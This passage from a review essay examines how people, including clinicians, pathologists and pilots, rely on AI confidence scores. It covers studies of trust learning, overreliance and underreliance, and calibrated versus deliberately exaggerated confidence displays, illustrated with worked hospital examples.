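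Li and Steyvers explain these results with a model of how people translate a displayed score into a belief about the AI's accuracy. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 70% has 0.85 and 90% has 2.20. If $c_t$ is the AI's confidence on trial $t$ and $v_t$ is the accuracy the person expects, then

$$\log\frac{v_t}{1-v_t} = b_t + w_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

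The intercept $b$ is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the accuracy a person expects at every score. The slope $w$ is sensitivity to confidence. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ takes every score at face value. Someone with a negative slope expects accuracy to fall as the score rises.

After each answer, the person compares the outcome with the expectation. The prediction error is $\delta_t = g_t - v_t$, where $g_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both parts of the belief then change:

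$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \alpha_b\,\delta_t \qquad\qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_w\,\delta_t \log\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine how much each error matters, and they can differ between right and wrong answers. Li and Steyvers estimated all these quantities from participants' choices.

Suppose someone in the overconfident group starts with $b = 0.6$ and $w = 0.6$, which are close to the estimated averages. The AI gives an answer with 70% confidence. The person's expected log-odds are 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 1.11, so she expects it to be right with a probability of 75%. It is wrong, so the prediction error is −0.75. For wrong answers in this group, the estimated learning rates were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity:

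- Baseline trust falls to 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.25.
- Sensitivity falls to 0.6 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.57.

The next time she sees 70%, her expected log-odds are 0.25 + 0.57 × 0.85 = 0.73, or a probability of about 68%. One error lowered her expectation by about seven percentage points, mostly by reducing her baseline trust. In this group, right answers affected sensitivity more than errors did. If the AI had instead been right with 90% confidence, her sensitivity would have risen from 0.6 to about 0.75.

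By the last trial, average baseline trust in the overconfident group had fallen to −1.9, and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. The next table converts the starting and final values into expected accuracy. Its last column gives the AI's true accuracy at each displayed score, calculated from the distributions that Li and Steyvers used to generate the scores.

| Displayed confidence | Expected accuracy at the start | Expected accuracy at the end | True accuracy |
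|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 75% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 81% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 87% | 99% | over 99% |

At first, people took high scores almost at face value and expected predictions with low scores to be correct more often than the scores indicated. They learned to distrust scores of 50% or 60%, but rightly came to trust scores of 80% and 90% even more.

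The table also shows that this task was much easier than using a typical overconfident classifier. The AI was overconfident on average, but its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and someone who knew the best cut-off could have correctly judged whether an answer was right 97% of the time. At hospital B, the 160 right answers and the 40 wrong ones all have the same 95% score. A clinician there could learn that answers scored 95% are right only 80% of the time, but she could not learn which 40 to reject from experience with the score alone.

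People may also learn less when confidence is less closely tied to being right. Stanciu and Fiser had 60 people watch two advisers, presented as other participants, make 120 decisions, with the correct answer shown each time. The viewers then had to bet on one of the advisers whenever they disagreed. The best strategy was to correct each adviser's stated confidence for past over- or underconfidence and choose the adviser with the higher result. The viewers did not follow this strategy, although the more confident adviser had more influence only when that adviser was also well calibrated. Comparing two advisers may be harder than judging one, and these advisers' confidence was also a weaker guide to whether they were right, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference mattered.

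### Rare errors, late outcomes and missing cases

Participants in the dot experiment saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. To see as many errors among answers displayed at 95%, a clinician would need about 125 scans at hospital B and about 500 at hospital A. She would also have to remember the scores, or look them up, when the diagnoses arrived.

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory is often late, ambiguous or absent. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when outcomes are delayed, but they did not test this. A patient may deteriorate because the classifier missed something, because the treatment failed, or for an unrelated reason, and the doctor may not be able to tell which.

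Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied a similar problem in a naval battle game. Each of 26 players divided aircraft between attack and defence once a minute, for up to seven minutes, with a separate AI adviser for each task. After a poor result, players often failed to identify the decision that had caused it, blamed the wrong adviser, and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure. No comparison group learned the consequences of each decision immediately, so the complexity of the game, rather than the delayed feedback, may have caused some of the confusion.

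Selective follow-up can make matters worse by misleading people about the score's accuracy. Suppose the classifier at hospital B labels 100 patients' scans "healthy" with 95% confidence, but 20 of the patients have pneumonia. The hospital sends all 100 home. If only five of the 20 return to the same hospital, its doctors will know of five errors in 100 answers, so the score will look perfectly calibrated. More experience of this kind will strengthen their trust in it.

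Following up a different set of cases could lead the reader to rely on the classifier too little. At hospital A, she and the classifier would disagree on 28 of the 200 scans, and the classifier would be right on 19 of those. If she seeks a confirmed diagnosis only when they disagree, she will find the classifier right 68% of the time and may conclude that its 95% confidence is badly inflated.

If people learn as the model describes, even complete and immediate feedback would not teach them that a score can be less reliable for some kinds of cases than for others. In the model, each person applies a single rule for translating scores into expected accuracy to every case. A clinician at hospital A who had learned that rule perfectly would still overestimate the classifier's accuracy for patients with earlier lung surgery, and she would discover this only by tracking those patients' outcomes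 separately.

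## Do domain experts overtrust uncertainty estimates too?

Most of the people in the experiments so far had no special knowledge of the task. Researchers have also studied pathologists, pilots and other professionals working with AI, but many of these experts saw only an answer, such as "melanoma", without an uncertainty estimate. Those studies can show whether experts rely too much on the answer, but not whether they overtrust uncertainty estimates.

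Even when experts see an estimate, they can follow a wrong answer without overtrusting the estimate. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis displayed at 95% confidence, the score may have persuaded her. But if it was displayed at 55%, she trusted the diagnosis despite the score, and would have done better to take the score more seriously.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

The closest study to a direct test is very small. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) showed five medical experts nine microscope images of blood cells, each with a classifier's prediction and an uncertainty score. Three predictions were right with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts said how much they agreed with each prediction. They agreed in 12 of the 30 responses to wrong predictions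 (40%).

Wang and colleagues conclude that experts are prone to overreliance even when they see uncertainty scores, but 30 responses are too few to establish this. If the responses were independent, the true rate of agreement with wrong predictions could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, and the real range is probably wider because each expert gave six responses. The study had no comparison group without scores, so it is unclear whether the scores increased or reduced this agreement. The experts also didn't record their own diagnosis first, so some of the agreement may not have been reliance.

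It also matters how many of the 12 responses were for each kind of wrong prediction, which the total doesn't show. If all 12 were for predictions with low uncertainty, the experts accepted 80% of those and none of the others, so they followed the score closely and it misled them. If the 12 were split evenly, the experts ignored the score.

The study also tested whether explaining the uncertainty helps. To produce the uncertainty score, a second network tries to rebuild the image from the features the classifier extracted. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar cell, and errors count for more in the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. Because the score is a sum over parts of the image, the system can show which parts contributed most. For one misclassified cell, it highlighted the unusual shape of the nucleus.

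The experts saw this explanation after giving their first response, and then said whether it had changed their confidence in the prediction. Their confidence tended to rise for right predictions and fall for wrong ones with high uncertainty. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. Confidence rose in four of those 15 responses, and the experts said this was because the explanation matched their own doubts about the cell. Apparently, an expert can come to trust a wrong prediction more when the explanation points to a difficulty she has already noticed. No expert reconsidered a prediction without seeing the explanation, so some of the changes may have come from thinking about the cell for longer.

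### Pathologists who overlooked low confidence

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) asked eight French pathologists to read 115 slides of larynx biopsies. Each pathologist read the slides once alone and once with AI, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The AI sorted the slides into normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade precancerous change, and invasive cancer. It displayed its confidence as a percentage, labelled as high or low.

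The AI missed six of the 39 invasive cancers, all with low confidence. Eight pathologists read each of these six cases with the AI, and they also missed the cancer in 19 of the 48 readings. In five of those 19, the same pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. Less experienced pathologists followed the AI in giving a much milder diagnosis, while specialists in head and neck disease made less serious mistakes, but this contrast is based on only a few readings.

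These five readings are evidence of overreliance on the AI's answers, but not of overtrust in its confidence score. The low score was a good warning on all six slides, and the pathologists gave it too little weight, even though they had been given a video tutorial and a written guide.

The pathologists more often made the opposite mistake and rejected a correct AI result. In 15 readings, the AI correctly identified an invasive cancer, 12 times with high confidence, but the pathologist diagnosed a high-grade precancerous change instead. The AI still helped overall, since the pathologists missed invasive cancer in about 54 of 312 readings without it and in 35 with it.

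Their agreement with the reference diagnoses also improved for cases where the AI's confidence was high, from 0.73 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It hardly changed for low-confidence cases (0.52 and 0.53). This could mean that most pathologists took the confidence score into account, or that they followed all the AI's answers to the same degree and gained less from the low-confidence ones because more of those were wrong.

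### Clinicians who barely reacted to an unsure AI

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Most judged the same images three times: alone, with the AI's answer, and with its answer plus an explanation. The explanation named the features the AI had found and labelled the evidence for each as "strong" if the AI's calibrated confidence was above 70% and "some" if it wasn't. The researchers counted the AI as confident if it had strong evidence of at least one feature.

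In the last round, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 out of 10 when the AI's certainty was high and 7.69 when it was low. Part of this small gap was not due to the display, because in the second round, when clinicians had no information about the AI's certainty, the averages for the same two groups of images were already 7.54 and 7.47. Clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions in the last round was 6.95 when its certainty was high and 6.96 when it was low.

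Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the AI. Over the two rounds with AI, trust averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they disagreed. They seem to have judged the AI mainly by their own opinion of the image, as people do with human advisers when they get no feedback.

The display may have been too subtle. To realise that the AI was unsure, a clinician had to notice that it had found no strong evidence of any feature. A plain "55%" beside the diagnosis might have had more effect. The confidence and trust ratings also don't measure what clinicians did when the AI was wrong. Clinicians agreed with its wrong answers 63% of the time in the second round and 67.9% in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. They saw the explanations and the certainty information together, so the study can't separate the effects of the two.

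### Pilots and an icing aid

The best evidence that experts can use an uncertainty estimate well comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a neural network that helped pilots detect and handle icing, which can make an aircraft stall. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw continual updates of its confidence.

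The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Unlike the medical studies above, this experiment had a comparison group that received the same kind of help without the confidence updates, so it can show what the updates added.

Pilots also get the quick feedback that clinicians often lack, because they soon see whether the aircraft recovers. The experiment compared conditions with and without confidence updates, so it can't show whether pilots would notice updates that were consistently too high.

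### Experts who saw only an answer

Other studies show how often experts follow a wrong answer that comes with no uncertainty estimate. Much of this research concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Their performance improved overall with the AI. But the paper also reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which counts cases where an expert's estimate was right without the AI and wrong after inaccurate advice. It cites rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

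Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's, and found that the two had nearly equal weight. If a pathologist's first estimate was 40% and the AI's was 60%, the final estimate would tend to be just under 50%. The researchers call this anchoring, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Averaging two independent and equally accurate estimates is a good way to reduce error, and the researchers note that moving about halfway towards independent advice is generally rational. However, the experts had no way of knowing when to move less.

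*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) studied 22 endoscopists who looked for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. The endoscopists disregarded correct AI advice and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while wrong advice led them to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 2%.

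This comparison makes overreliance look rarer than it was, because the AI could mislead endoscopists only in the 15% of cases where it was wrong. In 70 cases, an endoscopist was right without the AI and the AI was wrong. The endoscopists adopted the AI's answer in 20 of those cases (29%).

The AI marked suspicious areas with a coloured overlay that was either steady or flickering. The overlay was steady in 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but in only 37.5% of those that introduced one. Flickering was therefore a rough sign of uncertainty, although nobody had designed it as one. Roser and colleagues suggest that displaying a probability might help, but they did not test this.

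### Experts who seldom accepted good advice

The strongest evidence that experts rely on AI too little comes from a German study, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant. After each rating, the dermatologists saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers had told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 lesions.

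Comparing the dermatologists with Roser and colleagues' endoscopists gives the following rates:

| | Dermatologists | Endoscopists |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alone, AI right: stayed wrong | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 154 of 240 (64%) |
| Right alone, AI wrong: became wrong | 82 of 569 (14%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, to 65%. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI every time.

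Part of this reluctance may come from the scoring. A rating of a malignant lesion counted as right only if it was above 60, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 after seeing the AI's advice still counted as wrong. On average, though, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating.

The dermatologists also had no reason to treat the AI's confidence as a guide to individual cases. The researchers placed its ratings at random between 15 and 25 points from the end of the scale, so the AI always seemed to be 75% to 85% sure. That range matched its overall accuracy, but the ratings did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how dermatologists treat an AI's answers, but not about how they would use an informative confidence score.

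### Physicians, students and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) tested both lay people and physicians. The 623 lay people had to distinguish melanomas from moles with an AI that was right on 10 of 12 images. Those who saw only its prediction and confidence became 8.6 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 14.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Written explanations from a language model increased the gain to 13.4 points and the loss to 21.1.

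The 153 primary care physicians had a different task, naming the skin disease in each image. Their accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead researcher's department, about the version published in August 2026.

This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few right answers that the AI could lead them to abandon. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have relied on it too much without becoming less accurate. The physicians also didn't use much of the AI's help, since their first choice with AI was right about 33% of the time, while the AI was right in about 79% of cases.

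The 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians offer a better comparison. They deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did, which suggests clinical experience offers some protection. That protection was weaker when people saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own opinion. Columbia DBMI reports that this order made even the physicians more deferential.

### Why people respond too little to an accurate probability

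To learn whether people use an uncertainty estimate correctly, researchers need to know how an ideal user would use it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works this out for fact-checking. Its participants were paid online workers, not professional fact-checkers, who judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI's calibrated probability.

Agarwal and colleagues measured *V(x)*, the share of statements that people judged correctly when the AI gave a statement probability *x* of being true. Someone who always follows the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. For example, if the AI gives a probability of 95%, a follower will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, *V(x)* was significantly lower than a follower's accuracy, so people would have done better to follow the AI.

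People can respond too little to an AI's estimate because they doubt the AI or because they are too sure of themselves. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, and a person's own knowledge gives a 70% chance that a statement is false. Independently, the AI gives a 95% chance that it is true. Subtracting the log-odds combines the two correctly, and the result, 2.944 − 0.847 = 2.097, corresponds to an 89% chance that the statement is true. Someone who accepts the AI's 95% but treats her own 70% as 90% will arrive at 68%. If she treats it as 97%, she will reject the AI's answer.

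People in this experiment under-responded to the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. They gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on medical diagnosis, which attributed under-response to people's doubts about the AI. If both findings are correct, the remedy may differ between groups. Evidence of a classifier's accuracy could help a doctor who doubts it, but might do little for someone who overrates her own judgement.

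People also made less effort when the AI was confident, although this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. The same person can therefore check less carefully because of a high score and still give it too little weight in her final decision.

### Experience, time pressure, incentives and the task

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found conflicting results on whether domain experts show automation bias, even among studies where the AI plays a similar role. They attribute the conflict to poorly described tasks, experiments without a realistic context and too little testing with the intended users.

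Experience generally makes people rely on AI less, but not always more wisely. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists were more likely to keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong, but also more likely to reject right advice. Those with more than five years' experience gained no more from the AI than the others did. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, the four most expert endoscopists corrected 28% of their mistakes when the AI was right, compared with 38% for the other 18 endoscopists. The two groups gave in to wrong advice about equally often (28% for the experts and 29% for the others), although the experts' figure is based on only 18 cases.

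Time pressure probably explains little of the disagreement. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had for half of the images. Under time pressure, experts were no more likely to abandon a correct estimate, but they gave the AI's estimate more weight and made larger errors when it misled them. Working on a busy ward may therefore make overreliance more harmful but not more frequent. The researchers cite other studies in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and some in which it reduced reliance.

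We know even less about how incentives affect experts. The dermatologists in Germany were not paid, so some may not have bothered to reconsider their answers. But the fact-checkers had a financial reason to be accurate and still responded too little to the AI. None of these studies varied incentives among professionals, and none could reproduce the fear of harming a patient or being sued.

Differences between the tasks are a more convincing explanation. A pathologist estimating a percentage can move a little towards the AI's answer, while an endoscopist has to choose between two diagnoses. The physicians in the skin-disease study were rarely right on their own, so wrong advice had few right answers to overturn. In the blood-cell study, two thirds of the predictions were wrong. These differences can change the measured rate of overreliance even if the experts' attitude to AI is the same.

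### Whether overreliance or underreliance does more harm

Roser and colleagues suggest that blindly trusting the AI might have led the endoscopists to assess around 16% more cases correctly. That estimate is too high, because blind trust would also have lost them the cases in which they were right and the AI was wrong. With those cases subtracted, their accuracy would have risen by roughly 11 percentage points, from about 74% to 85%. Underreliance clearly did more harm than overreliance in that study, as it did for the dermatologists.

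This depends on the AI being more accurate than the people using it. In the two-hospital example, the classifier is right in 19 of its 28 disagreements with the reader at hospital A, but in only 16 of 52 at hospital B. The next table shows what would happen if the reader accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates as the endoscopists or the dermatologists did.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
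|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists' rates: errors corrected | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Endoscopists' rates: errors caused | 2.6 | 10.3 |
| Dermatologists' rates: errors corrected | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Dermatologists' rates: errors caused | 1.3 | 5.2 |

The classifier helps both kinds of reader at hospital A, where the main problem is that they accept too little of its advice, but it harms both at hospital B. There, even readers as sceptical as the dermatologists, who rejected 90% of the advice that would have corrected them, would make more mistakes with the classifier than without it.

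So neither side of the dispute is right in general. As AI improves, underreliance will become more harmful on familiar cases. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced the older GPT-4o in their fact-checking task, the best combination of people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. In unfamiliar settings, where a classifier's accuracy can fall without warning, overreliance can still be the greater danger. The two errors may also differ in seriousness, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary biopsy.

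### How strong is the direct evidence?

Direct evidence that experts overtrust uncertainty estimates is weak. None of these studies gave some professionals an accurate confidence score and others an inflated one, as the city-photograph experiment did with lay people. The blood-cell study included confident errors, but we can't tell from its 12 responses whether the low uncertainty scores persuaded anyone. In the larynx and melanoma studies, experts seem to have paid too little attention to signs that the AI was unsure.

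There is much better evidence that experts sometimes abandon a right answer because an AI gives a wrong one. The pathologists and endoscopists did this without seeing any confidence score, so the mistake doesn't require a misleading score, though one could make it more common. To find out, researchers would need to record experts' own diagnoses, then show them the same AI answers with randomly assigned accurate or inflated scores, including some answers on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

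## Does better calibration, or telling users about calibration, correct their reliance?

Developers can correct an overconfident classifier's confidence scores before users see them, or leave the scores unchanged and tell users how far to trust them. Researchers have tested both remedies, mostly on lay people, and neither has reliably improved decisions.

### Calibrating the score

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested calibration on two tasks. In one, 150 Mechanical Turk workers saw a model's estimate of the chance of rain and said how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Everyone worked through 20 cases and learned the real outcome after each.

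One group of workers saw the model's raw percentages and another saw calibrated ones. Calibration cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. Two more groups saw the raw or calibrated percentages adjusted for how people perceive probabilities. A fifth group saw adjusted percentages paired with random outcomes.

The adjustment comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller:

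$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Here $p$ is the displayed probability, $w(p)$ is the probability a person perceives, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used a value of 0.71, which an earlier survey had estimated for Americans. With this value, people perceive a displayed 90% as 79% and a displayed 10% as 17%. The researchers used an approximate inverse of the formula to adjust the displayed probability so that people would perceive the calibrated one. The exact inverse would display a calibrated 90% as about 97% and a calibrated 10% as about 4.5%.

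Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's decisions followed the percentages. Calibration plus the adjustment produced a significantly higher correlation than every other version, except the adjusted raw percentages in the loan task. Trust ratings did not differ significantly among the four versions with real outcomes.

A higher correlation does not mean better decisions, because someone who follows an overconfident model will also produce a high correlation. The adjustment also spreads the percentages further apart, which can raise the correlation even if people respond to each percentage point as they did before. In the rain task, people had only the forecast, so the results can't show whether calibration helps anyone decide when to overrule a model.

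The adjustment could be dangerous in a clinic. If the clinic tests everyone whose risk of disease is above 5%, a doctor who takes the displayed risk literally would not test a patient whose real risk of 10% appears as 4.5%.

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, measured whether people followed wrong advice. Their 50 participants, none with medical training, judged whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous with help from a classifier that was right on 12. Calibration lowered the classifier's average displayed confidence from 88% to 80%, which matched its accuracy. When people started with the right answer and the classifier was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer in 14 of 23 cases when shown the calibrated confidence, 12 of 24 when shown the uncalibrated confidence and 8 of 18 when shown neither. These differences could easily be due to chance.

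Participants were no more likely to switch when either percentage was high than when it was low. Calibration can't correct the reliance of people who ignore the score. But each display had only about a dozen users, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a calibrated score may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) looked for a better score in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants identified the period of a painting or the city in a photograph, detected sarcasm, or guessed whether someone had a high income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated.

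The researchers trained small neural networks to predict whether a person would respond to advice and by how much. They then searched for the change to the displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. If $a$ is the log-odds of the original confidence score, the new display is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha a + \beta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ stretches the scale and $\beta$ raises every score. With both set to 1, for example, 50% becomes 73%, 70% becomes 86% and 90% becomes 96%. The search chose a large value for $\beta$, which removed hesitant advice from the display.

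In a new test with 50 Americans per task, exaggerating the advice's confidence scores improved people's accuracy on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, exaggerated scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on the painting task and 1.7 points on the city task. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. On the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people without it were right only 64% of the time.

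The AI's large advantage in accuracy may explain why these results differ from those of the first city-photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, where overconfidence reduced the benefit of the advice. In that experiment, the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people it advised, so they had less to gain from following it more often.

Exaggeration, too, helps only when the AI is more accurate than the reader, which is a strong objection to using it in safety-critical work. Suppose exaggeration raises the share of disagreements in which the reader defers to the classifier from 30% to 50%, whether or not the classifier is right. She would get two more of the 200 scans right at hospital A, but four more wrong at hospital B, where she is more accurate than the classifier.

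Exaggerating confidence scores also removes warnings. A hospital that rechecks every answer below 70% would recheck nothing if the display never went below 73%. The benefit might fade if users learned to discount the inflated scores, as people given feedback did in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment.

Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or study how users adapt over time. Li and colleagues warn that someone with a vested interest could use the same technique to steer people into choices that harm them.

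The proposal does address a real problem. The German dermatologists, for example, rejected most of the advice that would have corrected their errors. Inflated scores might have helped them, but would also have left them without an accurate confidence score when the AI's prediction was uncertain.

### When a higher score should mean less trust

Even a perfectly calibrated score can lead a sensible user to the wrong decision if she knows things the model doesn't. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove this for yes-or-no decisions. They assume a rational user never becomes less willing to act when her own confidence or the AI's goes up. In some situations, every policy that meets this condition is worse than the best possible one, even though the AI is calibrated and the user's own confidence is informative.

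Suppose a classifier estimates the chance of pneumonia from a scan alone, while the doctor also sees the patient's symptoms and rates her own suspicion as low or high.

| Patients | Doctor's suspicion | Classifier's estimate | Number | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear scan, no symptoms | Low | 20% | 400 | 30 (7.5%) |
| Clear scan, strong symptoms | High | 20% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Shadow, often an old scar | High | 40% | 100 | 40 (40%) |

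The classifier is perfectly calibrated, because 100 of the 500 patients with clear scans are ill, as are 40 of the 100 patients whose scans show a shadow. The doctor's suspicion is also informative, because 55% of the patients she strongly suspects of being ill actually are, compared with 7.5% of the others.

If unnecessary treatment and missed treatment are equally bad, she should treat only the patients with a clear scan and strong symptoms, which gives 500 right decisions out of 600. But if she combines her level of suspicion with the score in the natural way, she can't treat a strongly suspected patient at 20% and leave another untreated at 40%. Her best option is then to treat both groups, which gives 480 right decisions.

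A real doctor could avoid this mistake by remembering why she was suspicious. She would need to know that the classifier uses only the scan, so its low estimate does not account for the symptoms.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the score separately for each level of the user's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the doctor would enter her level of suspicion before seeing the estimate. The display would show 7.5%, 70% and 40% for the three groups, and following these estimates would give the best result. The method adds a step to every case and requires enough confirmed diagnoses at each level of suspicion.

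Their first evidence was a reanalysis of human answers from the four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city photographs, where the AI's confidence and people's own confidence were best aligned. As the researchers point out, a comparison across different tasks can't show that better alignment caused the improvement.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) followed this with a card game in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*. In the study, 703 people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. When the AI's confidence fit their own better, people who had first guessed the less likely colour switched to the more likely one more often, by at least 15 percentage points.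 But the researchers varied the fit by changing which cards people saw, so the groups also had different information.

A better test of recalibration showed people similarly selected cards and changed only the AI's estimates. Recalibrating the estimates to suit people's own confidence improved their choices by about two percentage points.

Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) report in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* that fitting the score to the user may also make it easier to learn from experience. With four levels of user confidence and ten possible AI scores, a user might have to learn the right decision for 40 combinations. If the chance of disease always rises with both her confidence and the AI score, she needs to learn only one cut-off score for each confidence level. The proof assumes that she learns the true outcome after every decision,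 but clinicians often don't.

### Telling users that the AI is overconfident

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues left the AI's scores uncorrected but told participants how well calibrated they were. The 126 new participants did the same city-photograph task. Before ten practice photographs, they read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. After each practice photograph they learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end they saw the AI's overall accuracy and their own. They then judged 30 more photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

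In this experiment, 74% of people recognised the overconfident AI, up from 26% in the first. The table shows their decisions.

| | Overconfident AI, no support | Overconfident AI, with support | Well-calibrated AI, with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 41% | 32% | 29% |
| Rejected right advice | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy from advice | 7.2 points | 8.0 points | 12.5 points |
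| Trust in the AI's accuracy, out of 7 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |

People followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, so the gain in accuracy did not change significantly. They had good reason to distrust the confidence score, but they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

Telling people that the AI was underconfident also lowered their trust in its accuracy, from 5.0 to 4.4, even though learning that an AI is right more often than its scores suggest should make people more willing to follow it. They still rejected 80% of its correct advice. They seem to have taken any fault in the score as a sign of a poor AI. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) raises a similar concern that, with language models, methods meant to convey uncertainty can make people reject advice in general instead of choosing better when to follow it.

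Li and colleagues introduced the statement and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment which one changed people's behaviour. The statement probably contributed more to the rise in recognition, since ten photographs are too few to reveal a gap of ten percentage points. If so, the 74% figure partly measures how many people remembered what they had just read.

The change in reliance is harder to explain, because people may have become more cautious after reading the statement or after seeing the AI make three mistakes in ten. The group with the well-calibrated AI saw as many mistakes and behaved almost exactly as the corresponding group had without support. This suggests that the statement caused the change, but that group had read that its AI was well calibrated, which may have cancelled the effect of seeing the mistakes. To separate the two effects, researchers would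 need to give some people only the statement and others only the feedback.

Comparing the two experiments is also less reliable than comparing groups within one, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants between the experiments. In the overconfident groups, for example, 36% of participants in the second experiment had a master's degree, compared with 12% in the first.

The statement may have encouraged overcorrection. People learned from it that the AI was overconfident, but not by how much. The statement's example was an AI that displayed 90% confidence but was right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points, whereas the AI in the experiment was overconfident by only 10.

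### What a calibration report should contain

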